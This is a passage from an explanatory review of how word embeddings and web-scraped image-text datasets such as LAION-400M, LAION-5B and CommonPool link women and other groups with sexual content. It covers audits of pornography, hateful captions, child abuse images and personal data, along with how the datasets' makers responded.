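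Their other proof shows that when each set contains a single word, the effect size *d* is always 2 or −2, however small the differences are. In their example, "door" is more male than "curtain" if the reference words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female if they are "man" and "woman". The 2022 study used eight reference words on each side, so its scores are not automatically 2 or −2. But *d* can still be large when the gap in cosine is tiny, so the sexual words' scores are a poor measure of how strong the association is.

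Ethayarajh and colleagues also proposed a replacement, the relational inner product association. It multiplies a word's vector by a vector that represents the difference between male and female words, without dividing out the word's length. Because this measure has a direct interpretation in terms of word counts, they could compare how gendered a word is in the text with how gendered it becomes in the embedding. They did so for word2vec, an embedding method from Google, trained on Wikipedia:

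| Kind of word | Average strength of gender association in the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as "ballpark" (200 words) | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" (68 words) | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" (164 words) | 0.231 | 0.522 |

Training left the gender association of neutral words about the same and roughly doubled it for the other two groups. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to shared contexts, which bring two words closer than their direct co-occurrence would. If sexual words behave like "nurse", an embedding strengthens an association with women that is already present in the training text. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test sexual words or train GloVe, so the size of any such increase in GloVe is unknown.

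The choice of reference words can matter even with longer lists. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* reproduced the association of men's names with work and women's with family, but the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers used a much larger list of baby names. By contrast, the results of *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* held when any single gender word was left out. Swinger and colleagues avoided the problem for sexual vocabulary by using no gendered reference words, and still found "pornstar" and "busty" beside groups of mostly female names.

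The clustering also involved human judgement. Caliskan and colleagues chose eleven clusters partly by reading the results for different numbers of clusters. Another number might have merged the two sexual clusters, which differ mainly in capitalisation, or moved "girl" and "movies" to other clusters. It would not have changed the list of words, and the explicit terms on that list are easy to recognise whatever the clusters are called.

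*Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* labelled clusters in a Google News embedding automatically and found similar themes. The most frequent labels for male clusters concerned power, violence, religion and sports, and many female clusters concerned physical appearance. Caliskan and colleagues chose much the same names for their male clusters, but an embedding trained on news articles can't be used to check their pornographic clusters.

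*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) raises a different doubt, reporting that scores on word vectors don't predict what software does. It adds that WEAT began as an indicator that embeddings contain human-like associations, and that researchers later used it as a predictor without much justification. This is a good reason not to forecast a search engine's behaviour from GloVe scores, but it doesn't count against using them to describe the text GloVe was trained on, which is the narrower claim at issue here.

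### Agreement with facts outside the text

Gender scores correlate with statistics about men and women, which they should not do if they mostly reflected noise or word frequency. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* compared the GloVe scores of 62 occupations with official figures on the share of men and women in those jobs in the United Kingdom, and found a correlation of 0.57. Engineers and drivers scored as male, and nurses and housekeepers as female. "Secretary" scored among the most male occupations, perhaps because news reports often use it for members of a government.

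Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, trained separate embeddings on English-language tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries and 51 regions of the United States. Women tended to have more political power in countries where words about government were more closely associated with women relative to men, and this association accounted for 28 percent of the variation in an index of women's political power. Across the American regions, the pay gap tended to be wider where words about threats were more closely associated with women, and this association accounted for 51 percent of the variation in the gap.

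These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many combinations and used some of the places to select the words that worked best. To check for chance, they put four sets of random words through the same procedure, and none accounted for more than 9 percent of the variation in any statistic. Friedman and colleagues also compared embedding methods on three of the American results. GloVe did about as well as word2vec on one and clearly worse on the other two, including the pay gap, where GloVe accounted for 30 percent of the variation and word2vec for 61 percent. Valentini and colleagues found the strongest frequency distortion in GloVe, but we can't tell from these comparisons whether the distortion explains its weaker results.

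The associations also recur in very different kinds of text. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) found consistent gender stereotypes across more than 65 million words from conversations, books, films and television for both children and adults.

This evidence supports using gender scores for jobs, politics and familiar stereotypes. It supports using them for sexual words only indirectly, because we have no equivalent of employment records for checking whether "webcam" is associated with women. The obvious benchmark for these words is the text the embeddings were trained on.

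### Tracing an association to particular documents

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, developed a way to find which documents produce an association in GloVe. Their program subtracts a document's contribution from the table of word counts, estimates how the vectors of the test words would shift, and recalculates the effect size from the shifted vectors. Measuring the change directly would mean retraining GloVe without each document in turn, which would take far too long.

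They applied this to the association of men with science and women with the arts, in twenty years of *New York Times* articles and in the Simple English Wikipedia. To check the estimates, they removed sets of documents and retrained GloVe several times. The predicted changes matched the actual ones with an r² of at least 0.985, where 1 is perfect agreement. Removing the sets that the program had selected changed an effect size significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets.

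Most of the influential newspaper articles were obviously related to the association. Those that strengthened it included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all men. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms, so the association came partly from shared contexts. These results are strong evidence that gender scores depend on what documents are about.

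The same experiments show that a small number of documents can change the scores substantially. Removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, 0.07 percent of the total, reversed the association. In the Simple English Wikipedia, removing ten articles weakened it by 40 percent. The rarer a test word was, the more its vector moved, and many of the most influential documents contained "hers", the rarest of the female reference words. "Hers" is also one of the eight female reference words in the 2022 study. In the Wikipedia text that the Buenos Aires group used, it occurs 5,706 times, against 3.7 million for "her", yet the test gives the two words equal weight.

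Scores also vary between training runs on identical text, because GloVe starts from random vectors. In vectors trained on the *New York Times*, the science and arts effect averaged 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. Caliskan and colleagues analysed a single published set of vectors, so some words near the threshold might drop off the list in another run. A handful of pages should matter much less in Common Crawl than in the far smaller collections Brunet and colleagues used. A large network of near-identical pornographic pages could still have a lot of influence, which their method could in principle measure on a reconstructed crawl.

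## The 2021 audit of LAION-400M

Unlike the training data behind CLIP and GloVe, LAION-400M is public. In September 2021, a few weeks after its release, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe searched it for pornography and stereotypes. They reported the results in *Multimodal datasets*.

### How LAION-400M was built

LAION is a grassroots group that makes open datasets and models. According to *LAION-400M* (2021), the paper that presents the dataset, the group built it because no public collection was large enough to train a model like CLIP from scratch.

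*LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes how the dataset was built. Volunteers ran programs that searched Common Crawl's records of web pages from 2014 to 2021 for images with alt text. The programs downloaded the images and dropped those with fewer than five characters of alt text or a file smaller than 5 kilobytes. They then discarded every image-text pair whose CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.3. The makers chose this threshold by looking at examples, and found that 0.28 or 0.29 also seemed acceptable in many cases. About 414 million pairs remained.

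CLIP also served as the NSFW classifier ("not safe for work", mainly sexual content). It compared each image with a list of category words, such as "selfie", "landscape", "porn" and "sex". It tagged the image NSFW if the two closest words were both sexual, UNSURE if only one was, and UNLIKELY if neither was. The makers left most tagged images in the dataset so that users could filter them out. However, they deleted image-text pairs tagged NSFW or UNSURE if the text mentioned children or teenagers, because such images might be illegal. LAION-400M may therefore link "teen" with pornography less strongly than the web pages behind GloVe did.

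### CLIP as a filter

A threshold on CLIP's score keeps the captions that CLIP rates as close matches to their images. If CLIP associates pictures of women with sexual words, it will score sexual captions for those pictures higher than neutral ones, and a larger share of the sexual captions will pass the filter. A model trained on the remaining pairs would then learn a stronger association than the web contains.

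Birhane and colleagues illustrate the risk with a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. LAION's filter would have dropped a caption that correctly called her an astronaut, which scored 0.28, but kept one that called her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit", which scored 0.31. With an official portrait of Barack Obama, a caption repeating the false claim that he was born in Kenya passed, while an accurate one failed.

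The Collins example is weaker evidence of gender bias than it looks, because the false caption also mentions her smile and her orange suit, and those details may have raised its CLIP score. Changing only "astronaut" to "housewife" would be a better test. Both portraits still show that a false caption can score higher than a true one.

There is firmer evidence that CLIP's biases affect which data it selects. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examined LAION-2B, a later and larger set that LAION also filtered with CLIP. It found written words in 54.6 percent of the images, and about 60 percent of the captions for those images repeated at least one of the words shown. The paper concludes that LAION's collection process strongly favours such captions.

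Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, tested whether the filter treats groups of people differently. They took 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, another collection based on Common Crawl, and kept the 30 percent with the highest CLIP scores. Captions with a word for Latin American or Asian people passed more often if they also contained a word for women rather than men. Captions with "girl" or "queen" also passed more often with a word for women, and those with "technology" or "career" passed more often with a word for men. These differences could come from CLIP's bias or, as the researchers acknowledge, from some websites having more carefully written alt text than others.

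Hong and colleagues read the text of about 4,100 pairs from websites that a commercial service had classed as NSFW. They found 211 sexually explicit captions, of which only 11, or about 5 percent, passed the same filter. The sample is small, and CommonPool's makers had already run a separate filter for sexual text, so the 211 may not be typical of explicit captions. Still, the result counts against the idea that filtering with CLIP fills a dataset with pornographic captions. There is better evidence that it favours stereotyped captions among the ordinary ones.

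### What the searches returned

LAION released the dataset with an online search page that used CLIP to find the best matches for a user's words. Users soon complained about pornographic and violent results for harmless words, and on 12 September 2021 the auditors tried a range of words themselves.

The auditors searched for "big" and "small", "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "Black woman", and the family words "Aunty", "Mummy", "Maa" (mother, in several South Asian languages) and "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother). All returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. The auditors encountered images of rape and doctored pictures of famous women. The results for "Asian" and "Mummy" were examples of the problem that Caliskan and colleagues warned of a year later.

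The audit presents these results as blurred screenshots and doesn't report what share of each page was pornographic. It also doesn't include words for male relatives, such as "Uncle", for comparison. It therefore shows that innocent words could lead to pornography, but not how much more often this happened with words for women.

The searches also don't establish whether the fault lies with the data, the search tool or both, as Birhane and colleagues recognised. Images must be in the dataset to appear, but CLIP ranks them. Even if only one image in 300 were pornographic, the dataset would contain more than a million such images, enough to fill the first page of results for any word that CLIP associates with them.

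### Counting sexual words in the captions

To look at the data without the search tool, the auditors downloaded the list of captions and image addresses. They picked out the entries whose captions contained "Desi" (a word for people and things from the Indian subcontinent), "Latina" or "Nun", and counted how many had at least one of seven keywords in the caption or address: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a common obscenity.

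| Word | Captions with the word | Entries with a sexual keyword | Tagged NSFW | Tagged UNSURE | Tagged UNLIKELY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |

The last three columns show how the dataset's own tags classify the entries with a keyword.

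These percentages don't measure how much of the data is pornography, because the matched words have other uses. "Hot" also describes sauces and shades of pink, and "adult" is a clothing size, so a shop's listing for an "adult nun costume" would count. There would be far more false matches if the program matched parts of words, since "hot" occurs in "photo", "hotel" and "screenshot", "sex" in "Essex", and "rape" in "grape". "Photo" alone could add many, because it is common in captions and image addresses.

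The audit doesn't specify how it matched keywords. It evidently didn't count "Desi" inside longer words, because "design" must appear in far more than 34,516 of 414 million captions. But it describes the keyword check as testing whether a term "existed either in the TEXT or URL fields", which suggests looser matching. That would also be the natural choice for web addresses, which often run words together.

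If accidental matches are equally common for all three words, they explain at most 16.4 percentage points of the "Desi" figure, even if every "Nun" match was accidental. As a rough lower bound, that leaves about half of the "Desi" matches, or some 6,000 entries, that were not accidental. The assumption of equal accident rates is less safe for "Latina", which may be common in stock photo captions. The keyword list also omits "nude" and "naked", and its "xxxx" would not match the usual "xxx". The true share of sexual entries could therefore be higher or lower than the table shows.

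CLIP tagged only 164 of the 11,782 "Desi" matches as NSFW, or 1.4 percent. This could mean that most of the matches are accidents, or that the tags miss nearly all of the pornography. In the second case, a user who removes the images tagged NSFW to get a "safe" subset, as Schuhmann suggests, keeps most of the pornography. The tags and the keywords could also both be right, because the tags depend only on the image and the keywords only on the text. An ordinary photograph with a pornographic caption would match a keyword without being tagged NSFW.

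The tags support the auditors more for "Latina". CLIP placed at least one sexual category among its top two for 62 percent of the matches, which is hard to explain if the matches were mostly stray occurrences of "photo". However, CLIP may tend to classify pictures of Latina women as sexual, so its tags aren't independent evidence. A count of whole words would be better evidence, with "Latino" and "monk" for comparison and a person checking a sample of the matches.

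The count only partly answers the auditors' question. The search tool is probably not the only cause, because sexual words seem to be common in captions that contain "Desi" or "Latina". But CLIP had already filtered the captions that entered the dataset. Separating CLIP's influence from the web's would require the same count on the alt text before filtering.

### The claim that under 1 percent is NSFW

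In its announcement, LAION estimated that less than 1 percent of the dataset was NSFW and considered that low enough not to be an issue. The estimate comes from 3,456 pairs that the makers checked by hand, of which they judged 12, or 0.35 percent, to be NSFW. Given the sampling error, the true share is probably between 0.2 and 0.6 percent, so the estimate of less than 1 percent holds if the sample was random and their judgements were sound. In the whole dataset, 0.35 percent is about 1.4 million pairs.

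In the same check, the tags correctly marked only four of the 12 NSFW images and wrongly marked 73 harmless ones. Schuhmann describes the tagging as designed to miss little, even if that meant more false alarms, but in this sample it did badly on both counts. Twelve images are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but the result makes it more plausible that the tags also missed pornography among the "Desi" entries.

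The auditors compared their percentages with the 1 percent claim, but both can be true. Pornography can be rare in LAION-400M as a whole and common in the captions that contain "Latina", because the matches for all three words make up at most 0.006 percent of the dataset. A model learns about "Latina" mainly from the 37,769 pairs that include the word, so it can learn to associate the word with pornography even if the overall rate is low.

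*Multimodal datasets* makes one claim that conflicts with LAION's figure, that most images with alt text that can be scraped from the web are pornographic. It gives no source. LAION's makers found 12 pornographic images among 3,456. Filtering with CLIP may have lowered the share, but "most" could be right only if the filter removed nearly all of the pornography and little else.

### Harmless images with offensive captions

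The auditors also found many ordinary pictures with sexual or offensive words in their captions, often next to an accurate description. Some innocent photographs of schoolgirls had captions full of terms that people typically use to search for child abuse material. Birhane and colleagues attribute much of this to websites that fill alt text with popular search terms to attract visitors.

Such pairs matter because CLIP learns by matching images with captions. A sexual caption on an ordinary picture of a girl teaches the model to associate sexual words with ordinary pictures of girls, not just with pornography. The model would still learn this association if every pornographic image were removed from the dataset.

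LAION's safeguards were badly suited to catching offensive captions on harmless images. The dataset's makers searched a caption for references to children only if CLIP had tagged the image NSFW or UNSURE. A harmless school photograph would normally get the tag UNLIKELY and keep its caption, whatever it said.

Conversely, the audit reports that "mom", "sister", "daughter", "nun" and "daddy" appear often in the alt text of explicit images. A filter for sexual text would pass a caption like "mom", so only a check of the image would catch the pair. For Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about 3 million pairs, Google filtered images and text separately, then used a joint filter to check whether each image matched its text. The auditors recommend this approach. They also ask whether a model that learns from both images and text sexualises women more than one that learns from text alone, but did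 not train any models to find out.

### Whether scale makes up for noise

Cleaning on that level is expensive, and some developers doubted it was necessary. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained ALIGN, a Google model that works much like CLIP, on 1.8 billion pairs of images and alt text. They left out most of the cleaning steps used for Conceptual Captions and concluded that the scale of the data "can make up for its noise".

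They tested this by training the same model on the cleaned dataset and on random samples of their own data:

| Training data | Pictures matched with a correct caption | Images classified correctly from their nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9% | 48.7% |
| 3 million noisy pairs | 8.1% | 41.3% |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 15.8% | 47.9% |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 23.8% | 51.4% |

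The cleaned data gave much better results than the same number of noisy pairs, but worse results than four times as many. Collecting four times as much alt text is easy.

Birhane and colleagues object that this treats every bad caption as noise that correct captions elsewhere will average out. Random errors do average out. If a file name ends up as the caption of a dog in one place and of a bridge in another, the model learns nothing consistent from it, and more data dilutes it. Sexual captions on pictures of women are not random. Suppose 28 percent of the captions containing "Latina" are sexual. Collecting ten times as many pages of the same kind leaves the share at 28 percent and gives the model ten times as many examples of the association. The tests in the table could not detect this, because they measure how well a model recognises things, not what it associates with women.

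The auditors' phrase "scale beats noise" overstates the position of Jia and colleagues, who removed pornographic images from ALIGN's data and warned that harmful alt text could reinforce harms and that the data might need balancing to avoid stereotypes. Their results support a claim about accuracy but don't justify leaving sexual captions in a dataset, and the audit's objection to that is sound. Later research also counts against relying on scale. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, cite two studies that found more bias with a LAION dataset of 2 billion pairs.

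### Publishing, cleaning and the case for open data

LAION's team estimated that every $5,000 in donations would add at least a billion image-text pairs. At its fastest, the collection grew by 25 million pairs a day, using one graphics card and 100 CPU cores. But one person checking each of the 414 million pairs for one second, eight hours a day, would need 39 years without a day off. The auditors describe nausea, headaches and distress from looking at the material, and they worked away from their offices to avoid exposing colleagues to it.

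Automatic filters reduce the labour, but at this scale even a small error rate leaves many errors. If 0.1 percent of the images that passed a filter were abuse images, a dataset of a billion images would contain a million of them.

Datasets are also corrected late. ImageNet, a dataset of fewer than 15 million images used to train many vision systems, appeared in 2009, but its curators did not recommend removing about 2,700 of its categories for people until December 2019. According to the audit, developers largely ignored the recommendation and kept training models on the full version.

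Even so, Birhane and colleagues asked for LAION-400M to be restricted to non-commercial research rather than withdrawn. They point to three earlier image datasets that kept circulating on file-sharing sites, and were used in hundreds of papers, after their makers retracted them. LAION had released its list of links and captions under a licence that allows almost any use. Its announcement warned that the data was uncurated and not meant for real products, but the licence did not enforce this. Neither licence helps the women in the pictures, who never agreed to be in the dataset and mostly don't know that they are.

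The argument for openness is that outsiders can check the data. LAION makes a related argument for Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of a later dataset, which it presents as a basis for fully reproducible research. The audit depended on openness, since anyone could download LAION-400M's captions and repeat the count or improve its keywords. The auditors thought large companies' private datasets almost certainly had the same problems, and they called for independent inspectors to examine them.

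For CLIP, the auditors had to rely on indirect evidence. They examined a single unit in one version of the network, using a public tool that shows which images and words activate a unit most strongly. The images were pornographic, and the words included "erotic" and "nsfw". OpenAI's training data therefore probably contained pornography, but finding out which words for women accompanied it would require the captions.

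## Later audits of image-text datasets and the makers' responses

Before the 2021 audit of LAION-400M, Prabhu and Birhane's *Large image datasets* (2020) examined datasets with category labels instead of captions. It looked mainly at ImageNet and at 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of thumbnails that researchers at MIT and New York University had collected from search engines. In ImageNet, Prabhu and Birhane found pornographic pictures and voyeuristic ones taken on beaches or up women's skirts. They could easily identify people in such pictures, most of them women, with a face-search service. Tiny Images used slurs as category names, and nearly 2,000 of its pictures were labeled with the same racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. Its makers withdrew the set, which was a fifth the size of LAION-400M, in 2020. In a statement quoted by The Next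 Web (2020), they explained that the set was too large, and its 32-by-32-pixel images too small, to guarantee that checking by hand would remove everything offensive.

### Hateful captions in a larger dataset

LAION followed LAION-400M with LAION-5B, which has more than 5 billion pairs, over 2 billion of them with English captions. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared this English part, LAION-2B-en, with LAION-400M to see whether the larger set was worse. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger, and ran them through pysentimiento, an open program that detects misogyny and racism. The program estimates how likely each caption is to be hateful, to target a specific group and to be aggressive. The researchers flagged a caption if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5.

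They flagged 0.298 percent of the captions from LAION-400M and 0.344 percent of those from LAION-2B-en. At those rates, the full datasets would contain about 1.2 million and 8 million such captions. The paper reports an increase of "nearly 12%", a cautious figure that compares the top of the error range for the smaller set with the bottom of the range for the larger one. The central estimates differ by 15 percent, or about five more flagged captions per 10,000 in the larger set.

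The difference is too large to be chance, but size may not have caused it. LAION required a CLIP similarity of 0.30 for the smaller dataset and only 0.28 for the larger. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, and also that LAION may have drawn more heavily on poor parts of Common Crawl. The looser threshold is a plausible explanation because, in figures Hong and colleagues collected in 2024, a CLIP filter removed nearly all the explicit captions from NSFW websites but kept a quarter of all pairs from those sites. Relaxing such a filter should therefore raise the share of explicit captions. A fair test of size would filter a small and a large random sample from one crawl in the same way, and we would expect about the same share of hateful captions in both. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the idea that more data dilutes bad captions, because the larger dataset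 has more than six times as many bad captions and a slightly higher share of them.

The rates are less certain. One caption that scored 0.97 for hatefulness reads like the title of a pornographic video, and one that scored 0.90 is a political headline about immigrants and taxes. The total therefore mixes several kinds of text and doesn't measure sexual language about women. So few captions were flagged that if the program wrongly flagged two harmless captions in every thousand, those errors would make up most of the total.

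Birhane and colleagues then compared the captions with the scores of LAION's newer NSFW classifier, which rates only the image, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Of the images rated 0.5 or higher, 6.25 percent had a caption that was probably hateful, against 0.24 percent of the rest. But because far more images scored below 0.5, they had about two thirds of all such captions. A user who follows LAION's advice and removes the unsafe images keeps those captions. The researchers read some of them and found text about sexual violence against women beside inoffensive pictures, a combination much like one the 2021 audit had reported.

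### Sexual content and words for queer people

Terms for groups other than women are also linked to pornography in these datasets. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023), who work at Google, propose a routine for auditing who appears in a dataset, what else it contains and how the two are associated. They tried it on LAION-400M with terms for sexual identities, using one classifier to find the topics of the captions and another to detect sexual content in the images.

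Sexual topics were prominent for several of these terms, including the generally derogatory "transsexual". The most frequent topic for "heterosexuality" was "LGBT Porn", which may help explain the other results. People seldom call a man and a woman a heterosexual couple in a caption, so the word appears mostly where people sort material by sexuality, as pornographic websites do.

Díaz and colleagues warn that filtering out sexual content might remove nearly half of the instances of some identity terms. They call the analysis a toy example and do not report how accurate their classifiers were, so the figure is rough. It still suggests that a developer who removes pornography without adding other data could leave a model with far fewer examples of what a word like "lesbian" refers to.

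### Who is left out when CLIP selects the data

In 2024, Hong and colleagues sampled CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and filtered the pairs by CLIP score. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. Other researchers had found a similar pattern with blocklists, which delete text containing forbidden words, although OpenAI did not train CLIP to detect offensive text.

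To see whom the filter removes, the researchers used Amazon's face-analysis software to guess gender and age. In a sample of 100,000 images, about 11,000 showed a single face. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42 percent before filtering and by 64 percent afterwards. Among children and teenagers, female faces were more common than male ones and passed the filter more often. Above the age of 20, male faces were more common and passed more often, and older women passed much less often than men of the same age. The women who remain after filtering are therefore younger on average.

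The filter also favours English captions and Western websites. English captions made up 35.5 percent of a sample and passed 48 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for all pairs, as expected given that CLIP learned from English captions. Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains passed less often, and pairs from stock photo sites passed most often. Hong and colleagues call the pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that are already rare in the raw data tend to lose a larger share of their pairs. A program guessed the ages and genders, and differences in alt text may again explain part of the pattern.

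The CLIP filter removes many ordinary pictures but keeps some from pornographic websites. CommonPool's makers had already applied NSFW filters to both images and text. Hong and colleagues estimate that about 130 million of the remaining pairs came from websites that a commercial service classed as NSFW, and that about 33 million of these would also pass the CLIP filter. Explicit English captions were much rarer, at about 7 million before CLIP filtering and 350,000 after it. Five of the explicit captions that the researchers read contained words such as "teen" or "schoolgirl". The researchers point out that removing every pair from such websites would be a simple way to reduce the problem but would not eliminate it.

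### Personal data in CommonPool

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) later audited the same collection, CommonPool, for identifiable people. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1 percent of it, or 12.8 million pairs, and used software to read text in the images and flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers. Many of the flags were false alarms, so they counted an item only after checking it by hand. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, and estimated that the whole collection contains at least 136,000 images of real people's résumés.

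In 142 cases, the text paired with an image gave a person's full name along with their race, religion or sexual orientation. Twenty-two of these disclosed sexual orientation, and eight of the 22 came from news sites. In one case, which the researchers disguised, a high school student had given a news site a photograph and an interview about a queer event. The student's agreement to appear in a news article did not extend to being included in training data.

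CommonPool's makers supplied a tool that blurs faces to protect people. Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses the faces in at least 100 million images, and users can switch it off. People can ask for their pictures to be removed, but first they must discover that they are in the dataset. Deleting a picture from the web keeps it out of later downloads, but anyone who downloaded the collection earlier could still have it. By April 2025, 21.4 percent of the links had stopped working, nearly a fifth of those because the website refused access.

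### The withdrawal and reissue of LAION-5B

The most serious finding was that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel (2023) reported this in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which the Stanford Internet Observatory published in December 2023. The group's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, reports hundreds of known images and traces them to mainstream social media and adult video sites. The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images in child protection organisations' databases, without viewing the pictures themselves. This method mainly finds images those organisations have already recorded, so the true number may be higher.

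LAION (2023) announced on 19 December that it was taking its datasets offline. It later complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist only a day before the report came out. Other people kept their copies, as had happened with earlier withdrawn datasets. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, published their study of LAION-400M in 2025 using a copy from September 2022 that contained 90.7 percent of the original pairs.

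Models trained on the data also remained in circulation. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. In September 2024, PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* reported that the company Runway had recently removed one such generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the platform Hugging Face.

LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had compared its records with more than 16 million fingerprints from two child protection organisations and with further ones from Thiel, and it removed 2,236 matching links. LAION treats this as an upper limit for links to known abuse images, since many of the links were probably dead. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly leading to private information about children. LAION then applied broader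 filters, using the same 0-to-1 image ratings as before, and released two versions:

| Version | What the broader filter removed | Pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Images rated above 0.95 whose captions also contained suspicious keywords | 65 million (1.1%) |
| Research-safe | In addition, images rated above 0.45 | 176 million in total (3.0%) |

The research version keeps explicit images if their captions contain none of the keywords. It has about 111 million more pairs than the research-safe version, and many of these are probably legal pornography. The original dataset contained plenty of pornography. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, lists pornography, weapons, violence and racism among the main themes of the images that the makers' software had tagged as possibly inappropriate. The research-safe version removes most of the explicit images, but some remain.

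Neither version deals with sexual captions on ordinary photographs, because the broader filters remove a pair only if its image has a high rating. If about two thirds of the hateful captions in LAION-2B-en accompany images rated below 0.5, most of the hateful captions probably remained after the cleaning. A sexual caption on a harmless picture of a girl would probably have remained too. Repeating the 2021 keyword count for "Latina" and "Desi" on both versions would show how much of the association in the captions remains.

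### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't do such a count for most commercial models. When it released Re-LAION-5B, LAION listed GPT, CLIP, DALL-E, Claude and Gemini as closed models, and Llama, Mistral and Gemma as models with public weights. It wrote that developers in both groups withhold the training data, the method of assembling it, or both. In 2025, Hong and colleagues reported that users had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets 2.2 million times. The researchers couldn't tell whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool, because companies often do not disclose their training data.

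The developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen have disclosed a little more, acknowledging that they trained on parts of LAION-5B. Outsiders therefore know which public dataset to audit, but an audit describes a model's training data only if they also know which part the developer used and how it was filtered.

Without the image-text pairs, people outside the company can't count how often captions containing "girl" or "Asian" also contain sexual words. They also can't check whether the company excluded pornographic websites or deleted images later found to be illegal, or which people's pictures its filters removed. They can test the model for an association between women and sexual words, but the test doesn't show which captions or images produced that association.

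Hong and colleagues suggest in their 2024 study that when CLIP is used to select image-text pairs for open datasets, it may favour pairs that resemble its own training data. This would explain why common groups pass the filter more often. Checking this would require the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP, which OpenAI has not released.

### Remedies and their costs

Better documentation is the easiest remedy that critics propose, but it has rarely changed what people do. CommonPool came with a datasheet, a standard description of a dataset's contents and intended uses, which warned that sensitive data was "highly likely" to be present. Its makers intended it for academic research, yet its licence allows commercial use. Re-LAION-5B has the same mismatch between advice and licence as LAION-400M. Hong and colleagues recommended in 2024 that dataset makers use licences that forbid misuse. Birhane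 and colleagues want makers to publish the raw scores of several image and text detectors, so that someone building a tool to illustrate children's books can filter more strictly than someone producing stock photos.

Requiring consent would change much more. Prabhu and Birhane listed six large image datasets with pictures of people and counted no consensual images in any of them. They also note that a Creative Commons licence covers the photographer's copyright, not the consent of the person in the photograph. According to Hong and colleagues' 2025 analysis, European data protection law covers personal data even when it is public, while the laws of California and Oregon exempt much of what is publicly available. They argue for narrowing that exemption. One objection to a strict consent rule is that nobody can ask everyone in several billion pictures, so it would rule out datasets like these.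 Hong and colleagues would accept much of that, since their stated aim is to limit AI built on indiscriminate scraping.

The objection to careful curation is that it takes too many resources. Just downloading LAION-2B-en requires 6.2 terabytes of storage. Birhane and colleagues argue that assembling such a dataset takes less work than auditing it, and that the auditing mostly falls to researchers with few resources. They call for a system that gives independent auditors computing power. However, using fingerprint lists and removing known pornographic websites take little work, because no one has to look at the images.

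Lost coverage is a harder problem. If a filter removes half of the pairs that mention a group, the harm depends on what those pairs contained. A model loses little useful information about lesbians when pornographic pairs are removed. But if the filter reacts to the word "lesbian" and removes ordinary pairs, the model has more difficulty recognising the group, and the remaining pornography has more influence. Díaz and colleagues suggest adding new data to restore the balance, or tagging sexual text instead of deleting it, so that a model can still recognise such content but is less likely to produce it.

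Thiel also objected to the open release. PetaPixel quotes him as saying that a dataset scraped from the whole internet "should have been confined to a research operation, if anything". LAION again answers that outsiders can check open data. Thiel's own findings support this, since a company with the same links in a private dataset would have faced no such inspection. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that public criticism like their 2025 audit may even encourage secrecy. LAION now asks users of Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research, which makes casual access harder but keeps the dataset open to auditors.

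## Tests of CLIP for sexual objectification

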